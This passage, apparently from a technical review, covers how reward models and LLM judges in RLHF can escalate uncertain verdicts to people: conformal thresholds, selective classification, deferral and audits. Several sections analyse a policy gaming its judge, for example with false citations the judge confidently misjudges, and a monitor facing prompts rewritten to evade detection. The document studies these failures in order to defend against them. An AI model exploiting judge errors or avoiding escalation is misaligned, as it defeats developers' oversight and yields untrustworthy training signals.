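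Both uses of audits measure disagreement with the auditor, so labelling mistakes inflate the estimated error rate, as they do in calibration. A 1% error limit makes sense for tax answers that a specialist can check, but not for limericks that people disagree about.

### Learning a threshold from partial feedback

Several recent methods learn the threshold online without seeing every label. Their performance measure is regret, the method's total loss minus that of the best single threshold chosen in hindsight.

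Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a language model that answers a question or says "I don't know". The user gives each answer a thumbs up or down, so the system learns whether its answers are correct but gets no feedback when it abstains. The loss penalizes both abstentions and errors in excess of a limit α. Always abstaining never exceeds the limit, so a learner with low regret relative to always abstaining can't exceed it by much. The system also applies each reaction to every threshold that would have led to the same answer, which speeds up learning.

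The resulting limit applies to selective risk, even when an adversary chooses each question after seeing the system's earlier decisions. With 20,000 comparisons, 1,000 candidate thresholds and 60% acceptance, the limit at 90% confidence is about 15 points above the target error rate. With 2 million comparisons, it is about 1.4 points above the target. In a simulated conversation with a 10% target, the error rate was about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% when the system answered everything.

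The limit again applies only to the error rate over the whole stream. When Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of trivia questions, the error rate was 16% to 21% on the harder set and 5% to 7% on the easier one. When 80% of the questions came from the harder set, the overall error rate was as high as 13.8% after 60,000 questions.

Yang and colleagues' method returns a set of labels and receives the true label only when the set contains it. With two responses, this is full feedback, because if the set misses the human's choice, the person must have preferred the other response. Their proof also has a gap. It bounds the excess miss rate by the average regret plus a remainder, but they define the remainder to include the excess miss rate, which then cancels from both sides. Comparing the learner with a threshold that always returns every label gives a valid bound, but under their loss that bound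 drives the miss rate toward zero instead of α, so a judge would escalate nearly everything it might get wrong.

Neither method suits a reward model, because both need feedback on every accepted verdict. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume something much closer to escalation. On each round the learner either issues a prediction set or asks for the label, and it never finds out whether the sets it issued were correct. It asks at random, with probability T^(−1/3), and uses inverse-probability weights to estimate how every threshold would have performed. For a chosen level β and M thresholds, expected coverage is at least

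β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3).

With T = 20,000 and 32 thresholds, the learner asks for about 740 labels, but the shortfall is 17 points, so even β = 1 guarantees only 83% coverage. Reducing the shortfall to 5 points takes about 840,000 comparisons, or 42 of the developer's rounds. The same 740 labels would be more useful for auditing a fixed threshold. If the audit found no errors, it would bound the error rate at 0.4%.

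The proof also requires the adversary to fix the whole sequence in advance. This condition holds within one round, where the policy generates every pair before the judge evaluates any, but not across rounds, because the judge's verdicts affect the next policy.

The method performed better than the bound in a test on safety monitoring. Skalse and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort ordinary prompts into 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for different kinds of risk. When they gave it prompts rewritten to evade detection, its accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59%. With labels on about 5% of prompts, their method came close to adaptive conformal inference, which used every label. The rewritten prompts were a fixed set, though, so they did not change in response to the monitor.

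### Removing every rule caught in an error

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that sees a label only when it abstains, and allows an adversary who reacts to everything the learner does. A reward model faces the same conditions when it gets human labels only for the cases it escalates to people, while a policy trains against it.

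The learner starts with N rules, each of which answers some inputs and abstains on others. One of them always abstains. It then follows this procedure:

1. Keep every rule that no label has yet shown to be wrong.
2. If all remaining rules give the same output, including "abstain", use that output.
3. If they differ, toss a biased coin. With probability p, abstain, obtain the label and remove every rule that would have answered wrongly.
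4. Otherwise, give an answer proposed by one of the remaining rules.

The coin exposes each mistake with probability p, so a rule makes about 1/p mistakes on average before it is eliminated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner makes at most 9N log(2N/δ)/p mistakes. The coin causes about pT extra abstentions over T inputs. Gangrade and colleagues compare the learner's total abstentions with those of the best error-free rule, the one that abstains least among rules that make no mistakes on the whole sequence. Setting p = T^(−μ) gives on the order of T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) excess abstentions.

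If the rules are 20 thresholds on one judge's score gap, the strictest of which escalates everything, the procedure becomes a random audit. The judge decides the pairs that the loosest surviving threshold accepts, except for a random share p that go to a person. Each error found removes at least one threshold, and only 19 can be removed. On average, at most (1 − p)/p errors are missed for each one found. With p = 10%, the judge therefore makes at most 19 × 9 = 171 mistakes on average, however the policy behaves, and escalates at most 2,000 extra pairs out of 20,000. With p = 1%, the limits are 1,881 mistakes and 200 extra pairs. The general theorem allows about 10,800 mistakes at p = 10% and δ = 0.1, because it also covers unrelated rules.

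No method can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor as T grows, even when the inputs come from a fixed distribution. For example, a judge might be either always right on one type of pair or wrong one time in 200. If it is wrong one time in 200, a learner that audits only 200 such pairs has a fair chance of seeing no errors, and would then go on accepting the wrong verdicts. In general, the number of mistakes multiplied by the number of excess abstentions must be at least on the order of T.

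The result depends on the assumption that a useful rule in the set makes no mistakes. Without it, the limit on mistakes still holds, but the limit on abstentions is no longer useful. If every threshold accepts some verdict that a person disagrees with, the best error-free rule is to escalate everything, and the judge does so after at most 19 discoveries. The assumption fails for a reward model on ordinary preference data, where two annotators agree only about 70% of the time.

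Gangrade and colleagues relaxed the procedure in their experiments, removing a rule only when its observed mistakes exceeded a small tolerated rate plus a margin for noise. They used 600 classifiers, none of them error-free, on image and gas-sensor data. The learner's mistakes and abstentions came close to those of the best classifier chosen afterwards with every label available. No adversary chose the data in these tests, and Gangrade and colleagues leave a proof for the relaxed version to future work.

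### Answering only when every plausible rule agrees

A stricter approach rules out mistakes. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, keep every rule in a known class that fits all the labelled examples, and answer only when those rules agree. If the true rule belongs to the class, it is one of the rules kept, so every answer is correct. This holds for any input, including one a policy wrote to deceive the judge. No other method that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases.

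The guarantee on acceptance is weaker because it requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones and, for a finite class of rules, many more labels than there are rules. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any error-free method has to reject everything, though acceptance can be high when the data come from a mixture of normal distributions.

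For linear classifiers, the test is simple. The developer adds the new case to the labelled data twice, once with each possible label, and checks whether a linear rule can fit each version. If it can fit both, the case goes to a person. The same test works on the last layer of a reward model, which typically computes a weighted sum of features. Suppose there are 4,096 features and 1,000 labelled pairs. If the new pair's features are not a linear combination of those already seen, then for either answer to the new pair, some set of weights fits that answer and all the old labels. The reward model would therefore send almost every case to a person, and even more if the rest of the network could vary too.

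The other obstacle is noise, since no fixed rule fits all the labels if annotators give different answers to the same pair. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extend the method to noisy data. Their classifier matches the best rule in the class on the cases it accepts, though that rule may itself make mistakes. Finding the exact set of cases to reject is computationally hard, so they use an approximation in practice.

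*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) applies the same idea to a stream of inputs that may depend on the learner's behavior. The learner must be accurate whenever it answers, apart from a small chance of failure. When it outputs "I don't know", it receives the label. If the class of rules is finite and the labels have no noise, each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so the learner can output it at most as many times as the number of rules minus one.

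In one example, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever a certain patron is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 10 patrons there are 90 possible pairs of culprit and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 89 requests to predict every future evening. Memorizing the outcome for each possible group of patrons could take 1,024 requests.

The number of requests grows quickly for richer classes. To predict a linear function of d features to within ε from noisy labels, the known bound is on the order of d³/ε⁴. For 4,096 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 700 trillion requests, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) proposes this kind of learning for predicting people's answers to questions, which is what a reward model does, but notes that it is hard to prove anything for classes beyond a small set of experts or linear predictors.

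### Looking at the whole batch before answering

A policy can defeat a fixed threshold by finding one error that the judge makes confidently and repeating it. Each copy passes the threshold when the judge considers one pair at a time, but the copies may stand out as a cluster in a whole batch. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this batch-level information in a method that accepts arbitrary test inputs, as long as the learner receives all of them, without labels, before it chooses which to answer.

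Their algorithm first trains a classifier on the labelled data. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs. The algorithm rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more large disagreements. The error rate on the test inputs plus the rejection rate on inputs like the training data is at most on the order of √(d/n), where n is the number of labelled examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way.

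RLHF in large rounds meets the requirement to see the inputs first, because the developer has all 20,000 pairs before using any verdict. The limit on complexity is a problem, though, because a linear rule on 4,096 features has a VC dimension of 4,096, so a limit of 10% requires roughly 400,000 labelled pairs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A whole network has a far larger VC dimension.

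The method also assumes that the correct rule belongs to the class. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below the order of √η. In the running example, even a judge that always picks the majority's choice could disagree with 22% of the labels, which would make √η about 0.47. If the policy's new responses look nothing like π_0's, the algorithm may have to reject all of them.

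Searching for a second classifier could still be useful without the theorem. A developer could train a second reward model to match the first on old labels while disagreeing with it as much as possible on the new round, then escalate the pairs where the two models differ. This would deliberately produce disagreements that arise only by chance in an ordinary ensemble, although no one in these studies has tried it on a reward model.

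*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to see the inputs in advance. Inputs come from a fixed "clean" distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner is penalized for every mistake and for abstaining on clean inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. It abstains when each label would leave a rich set of possible rules, and otherwise predicts the label that leaves the richer set. Each mistake therefore makes the set of possible rules much less rich, which can happen only a limited number of times.

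When the learner knows the clean distribution, Goel and colleagues prove a limit on the order of d² log T for mistakes and clean abstentions combined. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) lowers the limit on mistakes to d log(1 + T)/log(4/3), with at most two clean abstentions on average. For T = 20,000 inputs, that limit is 344 mistakes when d = 10 and about 141,000 when d = 4,096, which is more than the number of inputs.

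Blanchard and colleagues show that if the learner does not know the clean distribution and the adversary fixes the insertions in advance, the best possible trade-off is about T^μ mistakes against dT^(1−μ) abstentions on clean inputs. This has the same dependence on T as Gangrade and colleagues' result, although the feedback differs. Goel and colleagues' learner sees the label after every input, and Blanchard and colleagues also study a version in which abstaining hides it. Escalation instead reveals the label only when the judge abstains.

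Both papers assume that every label, even on an inserted input, follows one rule from a class of limited complexity. A reward model trained on noisy preferences does not meet that condition. The guarantee of few abstentions on clean inputs also stops being useful once the policy has moved. If we treat π_0's responses as clean and the new policy's as inserted, the judge may escalate every new pair without violating that guarantee.

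### Asking for help to avoid a catastrophe

For some errors, even a very low average rate is too high. If each of 20,000 verdicts has a one in 10,000 chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance of at least one such harm is 86%. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore measure success by multiplying together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. The learner can ask a mentor what to do, and gets no other feedback. The aim is that, as the number of steps grows, the learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

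In general, fresh human labels cannot keep the threshold valid under every policy. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner whose requests for help become rare is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor it asks would always avoid one. Their positive result also assumes that the mentor's behavior follows a rule from a class that is learnable online, and that advice carries over between similar situations. The second assumption formally means that, for some constant L, using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

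The second assumption is hard to satisfy for text. Changing one digit in a dose can make safe medical advice dangerous. The distance between those two answers would have to be large, and a reward model whose internal features reliably separated such answers could already detect the error.

The first assumption is easier to satisfy if the policy cannot concentrate on rare inputs. For a class with a finite VC dimension, Plaut and colleagues cap the density ratio, requiring each input's distribution to be at most 1/σ times a fixed reference distribution, for some σ above zero. A developer can meet this requirement with σ = 1/16 by clipping the policy so that no pair becomes more than 16 times as probable as under π_0. The developer could therefore combine clipping with asking for help, although the mentor's judgments would still have to follow a rule simple enough to learn.

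## How should an escalation rule for a reward model be designed?

A workable rule sets its threshold on human-labelled pairs, sends the less certain comparisons to people, and tests the accepted verdicts before each policy update. Proofs cover the threshold and the test, but the developer has to use judgment to decide what reward a policy should get for an escalated response and when to stop training.

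### The first round

The developer first chooses the error limit. No theorem can supply it, because it depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with the expense of a label. Suppose they keep the 10% limit on errors among accepted verdicts, label 1,000 pairs from π_0, and choose a threshold with the fixed-order binomial test. The threshold accepts the reward model's verdicts on 500 of the pairs, and 35 of those verdicts are wrong.

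The starting policy also writes the 20,000 pairs of the first round, so the test's proven guarantee applies in full, provided the prompts and the annotators stay the same. The judge accepts about 10,000 pairs and probably gets about 700 of them wrong, and people label the other 10,000. How many people should label each pair is also a judgment call, which depends on whether the pairs are hard for the judge or people disagree about them.

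The training algorithm then needs a reward for every response. The judge's verdict supplies the reward for an accepted pair. For an escalated pair, the developer has to wait for the human label, drop the pair, assign a neutral value or impose a penalty.

### What an escalated response should earn

A policy adapts to whatever reward an escalated response gets, whereas an image classifier's abstentions don't change the next photograph it sees. Suppose the policy can answer a tax question in three ways, and each answer competes with an ordinary one from π_0. The numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives.

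| | Judge accepts and the answer wins | Judge accepts and the answer loses | Judge escalates | People prefer the answer when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Detailed answer | 50% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| False citation | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

If a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, the average rewards are:

| Reward for an escalated response | Plain answer | Detailed answer | False citation |
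|---|---|---|---|
| The human verdict | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A neutral value of 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A penalty of −0.5 | −0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Waiting for the human verdict is the only option that ranks the detailed answer first. The penalty encourages better answers by widening the detailed answer's lead over the plain one from 0.50 to 0.55, but it also widens the false citation's lead from 0.80 to 1.00. A policy can avoid escalation by writing a clearly better answer or one that the judge confidently misjudges, and the penalty favors whichever kind the judge escalates less often.

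Dropping the pair has a similar effect. A dropped pair leaves the policy unchanged, as if the response had earned the average reward. Detailed answers and false citations both earn a reward of 1 when the judge decides, but the judge decides on 80% of the false citations and only 50% of the detailed answers. On average, training therefore reinforces each sampled false citation 1.6 times as strongly as each sampled detailed answer.

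Waiting does not correct the errors that the judge accepts. The false citation still earns a higher average reward than the plain answer, because people see only a fifth of the false citations. If hurried reviewers approve that fifth too, the false citation's average reward rises to 1 and exceeds the detailed answer's.

With large rounds, waiting for labels only delays the developer. If 10,000 labels would take too long, the developer can label a random quarter of the escalated pairs and count each label four times. This keeps the average update the same but makes individual updates noisier. A policy that updates after every 64 comparisons will have changed before the labels arrive, so the developer also has to correct for the change in how likely the policy is to produce each response.

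The closest experiments on unseen rewards are in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026), which trained a simulated robot to water plants on a grid. The robot saw its reward for a step only if it requested monitoring for that step, which subtracted 0.2 from its score. When unseen rewards were counted as zero, the robot requested monitoring all the time. When steps with unseen rewards were discarded, it requested monitoring whenever it watered a plant. When a reward model trained on monitored steps filled in the missing rewards, it stopped requesting monitoring and came close to the best possible score.

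The neutral value and dropping therefore both led the agent to favor steps with a visible reward. This behavior was only wasteful, because monitoring always revealed the true reward. By the same reasoning, a policy in RLHF would favor responses on which the judge does not abstain, including those it gets wrong.

Filling in a missing reward with an estimate is also risky, because the estimate can be wrong. In another test, cacti grew only in the unmonitored half of the room, and the agent lost a point for watering one but never saw the penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants. In a further test with unfamiliar plants, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained the agent on the worst of ten sampled reward models. The agent then gave about 80% less water to the unfamiliar plant it had watered most, and slightly more to ordinary plants.

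*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that assuming the worst in this way gives the best worst-case result when nobody can ever observe the outcome. But a developer can usually learn the outcome of an escalated pair by asking someone, so this theoretical result supports a penalty only where no reviewer could judge the pair.

Other experiments let the language model itself decline to answer, and suggest that penalties for wrong answers control abstention only crudely. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gave a small model a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a math problem, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. At the model's initial accuracy of about 70%, answering and abstaining had the same expected reward when λ was 2.34. At 1.25 times this break-even penalty, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had found harder and 1% of the rest. At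 four times the break-even penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

Such a change may be hard to undo. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) describes a model that learns a single probability of answering. Once this probability is close to zero, neither the reward nor the KL penalty provides enough gradient to raise it. A harsh penalty on escalation might likewise stop a policy from attempting a whole class of difficult answers, and the policy might not start attempting them again after the penalty is removed.

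Changing the reward for abstaining also leaves the reward for undetected errors in place. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* raised the credit for "I don't know" while training with a lenient judge. One model still abstained only half as often as it did when trained with the answer key, and it gave twice as many wrong answers.

### Lowering the reward where the judge is uncertain

Instead of escalating, the developer could let the judge score everything and reduce the rewards it is unsure of. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the deduction should be. They imagine an adversary who can replace the model's distribution over possible rewards r with a worse one, at a cost of β for each nat of KL divergence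 between the two. The lowest average reward, with that cost added, is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, this formula gives the average reward, and when β is very small, it gives the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set β to the weight of the KL penalty that already restrains the policy, though they note that the two could differ.

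Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 3 and the other two score it −1. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84. The variance formula, which Hahami and colleagues recommend as the default for small ensembles, gives −12, far below any model's score. Such a split would also be a good reason to ask a person. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well policies trained with these deductions would perform.

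*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* shrinks an uncertain response's influence instead of lowering its reward. The method multiplies the response's usual credit, the distance between its score and its group's average, by

signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance),

and estimates the noise from the width of a conformal interval. If the noise variance is three times the signal variance, the response keeps a quarter of its influence. This is closer to dropping the pair than to penalizing it.

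In the paper's example, a padded answer scores 20 and a good, brief one scores 8, in a group that averages 9. The method removes nearly all of the padded answer's credit but keeps its score in the average, so the good answer is still below average and training makes it less probable. In the reported experiments, the method predicted rewards more accurately than the alternatives on the responses it was most confident about, but these experiments used only fixed datasets and did not train a policy. The method's intervals also assume exchangeability, which training breaks.

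All these methods depend on large errors coming with high uncertainty. Singha (2026) assumes this explicitly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, bounding the expected error in a reward by an increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Singha's method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots with synthetic annotators. The assumption is doubtful when a policy is attacking the judge. In Wang's study, a judge accepted a wrong sum with 82% confidence, so a deduction for uncertainty would have been small.

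### Asking a stronger model

A stronger model can supply new information about which response is better. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can hand its task to a larger one. Once the small model has finished, it should hand over if its probability of being right is below

q − γ/L,

where q is the larger model's accuracy, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. This is the deferral rule with a model in place of the person. It treats q as the same however uncertain the small model is.

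The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that the threshold for handing over a pair should depend on how hard the pair is. On RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 94% of the easy pairs and 79% of the hard ones, while their reward model was right on only 45% of the hard ones. If we count each handover as 0.02 of an error, the reward model should hand over an easy pair when its confidence is below 92% and a hard pair when it is below 77%. A single threshold based on DeepSeek-R1's overall accuracy would be 86%.

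Xu and colleagues also treat any decisive verdict from the stronger model as nearly certain. If "nearly certain" means 99%, each verdict counts as a score gap of 4.6, however close the two responses were. One mistake would then carry as much weight as three correct verdicts with a gap of 1.4 each.

A stronger model can correct a reward model's errors of fact and reasoning, but only human labels show whether people agree with the stronger model. Human labels can also reveal an error that both models make confidently, or a change in what annotators want. A sensible arrangement would send checkable questions to the stronger model first. People would handle matters of preference and cases where the models disagree, and would audit a random sample of both models' decisions. This division is a judgment call, and the developer should revise it if the audits show that the stronger model has started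 making the same mistakes as the reward model.

### When reviewers are busy

So far, the cost of asking a person has been fixed. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue. Questions arrive one at a time with a language model's answer, and the system either gives that answer or sends the question to experts with limited time. The best rule defers when the model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below

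1 − M/c_e,

where c_e is the cost of an error and M is the cost of one more review, including the delay it is expected to cause.

In their main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. If the experts could answer immediately, the threshold would be 75%, as in Chow's rule. When they have only a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round, the formula gives these thresholds for the last round:

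| Questions already waiting | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 44% |

A calibrated judge choosing between two responses is right at least half the time, so it would escalate nothing when three questions are waiting. The threshold rises again as the queue shortens or the experts work faster. When the queue is full, the system has to accept every answer the judge gives.

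Uncertain pairs may also take longer to review. When Xu and colleagues sent the most uncertain 44% of RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1, the evaluation took 15% longer than when they sent the same number of random pairs. If people slow down in the same way, a workload estimate based only on the number of escalations will be too low.

The system of Saketos and colleagues estimates its own accuracy only from deferred questions that experts have already answered. It uses a cautious lower estimate at each confidence level, so it keeps deferring until it has enough evidence. A few lucky answers can inflate a plain average and make the system stop deferring before it has the evidence to correct the estimate. Taking the model's confidence at face value worked badly on medical questions, where the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its sampled answers agreed.

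Their proofs assume that the questions keep coming from the same distribution and that the experts are always right. The first assumption fails in RLHF, and the system collects no expert labels at the confidence levels where it accepts verdicts automatically, so the developer would still need to audit a random sample of accepted verdicts.

### A fixed budget or a fixed error rate

A rule that minimizes cost accepts more errors when reviewers fall behind, but a rule with an error guarantee has to keep sending them pairs. Suppose the developer promises to buy at most 10,000 labels a round, to keep joint risk at or below 5%, and to give all 20,000 pairs a verdict. The judge then has to decide at least 10,000 pairs alone. If training has made its verdicts on the new responses no better than coin tosses, about 5,000 of them will be wrong, a joint risk of 25%. Changing the threshold can't lower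 that risk, because the developer has already used all 10,000 labels.

The promises can also fail after a much smaller change. If the judge still accepts half the pairs but its error rate on them rises from 7% to 14%, joint risk rises from 3.5% to 7%. The developer can't escalate more pairs because the budget is already used up.

Clipping the policy limits the damage, but the developer still needs some slack in the budget and the error rate. If no pair becomes more than 1.4 times as probable, joint risk can rise from 3.5% to at most 4.9%, and escalations could rise from 10,000 to 14,000.

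The developer can keep both the budget and the error limit by leaving some pairs undecided. For example, they could label 10,000 random pairs and discard the rest. None of the judge's errors would then reach the policy, but the policy would learn from half as many comparisons. If that leaves too few reliable labels for a useful update, the developer should pause training.

### The second round

After the first update, the developer computes how much more probable each pair is under π_1 than under π_0. If the KL divergence is 2 nats per pair, the normal approximation used earlier implies that the 1,000 old calibration labels are about as informative as 18 new ones. The developer can then clip the policy or pay for new labels, which is a judgment call. Clipping makes more sense when the main concern is rare, severe errors that an audit would probably miss, and new labels make more sense when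 the policy has to change a lot to improve.

The developer chooses new labels. The policy π_1 writes 20,000 pairs, and the old threshold accepts 12,000 of them, up from 10,000. The judge may have become more accurate or easier to fool, so before using any of the verdicts, the developer has people check a random 300 of the accepted ones:

| Errors in 300 audits | What the developer can conclude, with 95% confidence | Next step |
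|---|---|---|
| 21 or fewer | The error rate is below 10% | Use the verdicts |
| 22 to 39 | Neither | Audit more, with a stricter test to allow for the second look |
| 40 or more | The error rate is above 10% | Reject the verdicts |

Suppose the reward model got 45 of the 300 audited pairs wrong, an error rate of 15%. The 100 pairs with the widest score gaps account for 25 of those errors, and the other 200 account for 20. Tightening the threshold to keep only the widest third would raise the error rate from 15% to 25%. If the widest third had contained only five errors, a stricter threshold would have been reasonable.

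The developer therefore discards the accepted verdicts and retrains the reward model on labelled pairs from this round. To calibrate the new model, they set aside 1,000 pairs chosen at random from all 20,000, not just from the escalated ones, and have people label them. The binomial guarantee then applies again to pairs from π_1.

The guarantee covers π_1's pairs but doesn't show whether training should resume from π_1. That policy learned from a round with about 700 wrong verdicts, and the audit suggests that it has started to exploit the judge's mistakes. Returning to π_0 loses the improvements from the first round but is probably safer here.

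### When to pause training

Escalating more pairs helps when the errors lie just above the threshold and reviewers can correct them. Each sign below suggests that one of those conditions does not hold. The signs follow from the reasoning above, and their exact cut-offs are a matter of judgment.

| Sign | Why more escalation is unlikely to help |
|---|---|
| Audited errors are at least as common among wide score gaps as among narrow ones | A stricter threshold would keep the worst errors |
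| The judge's scores rise, but people do not prefer the new responses to the old ones in blind comparisons | The policy is probably gaining reward from errors |
| Specialists with more time overturn many of the reviewers' labels | Escalated pairs would also get wrong labels |
| Reviewers cannot finish the escalated pairs before the next round | The backlog would keep growing, or the judge would have to accept more |

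The developer should set the cut-offs before training starts, because once scores are rising they may be tempted to run one more update. A pause stops only the policy updates, so people can keep labelling random pairs from the current policy while the developer repairs the judge. Training can then restart from the last policy for which the judge's verdicts passed an audit.
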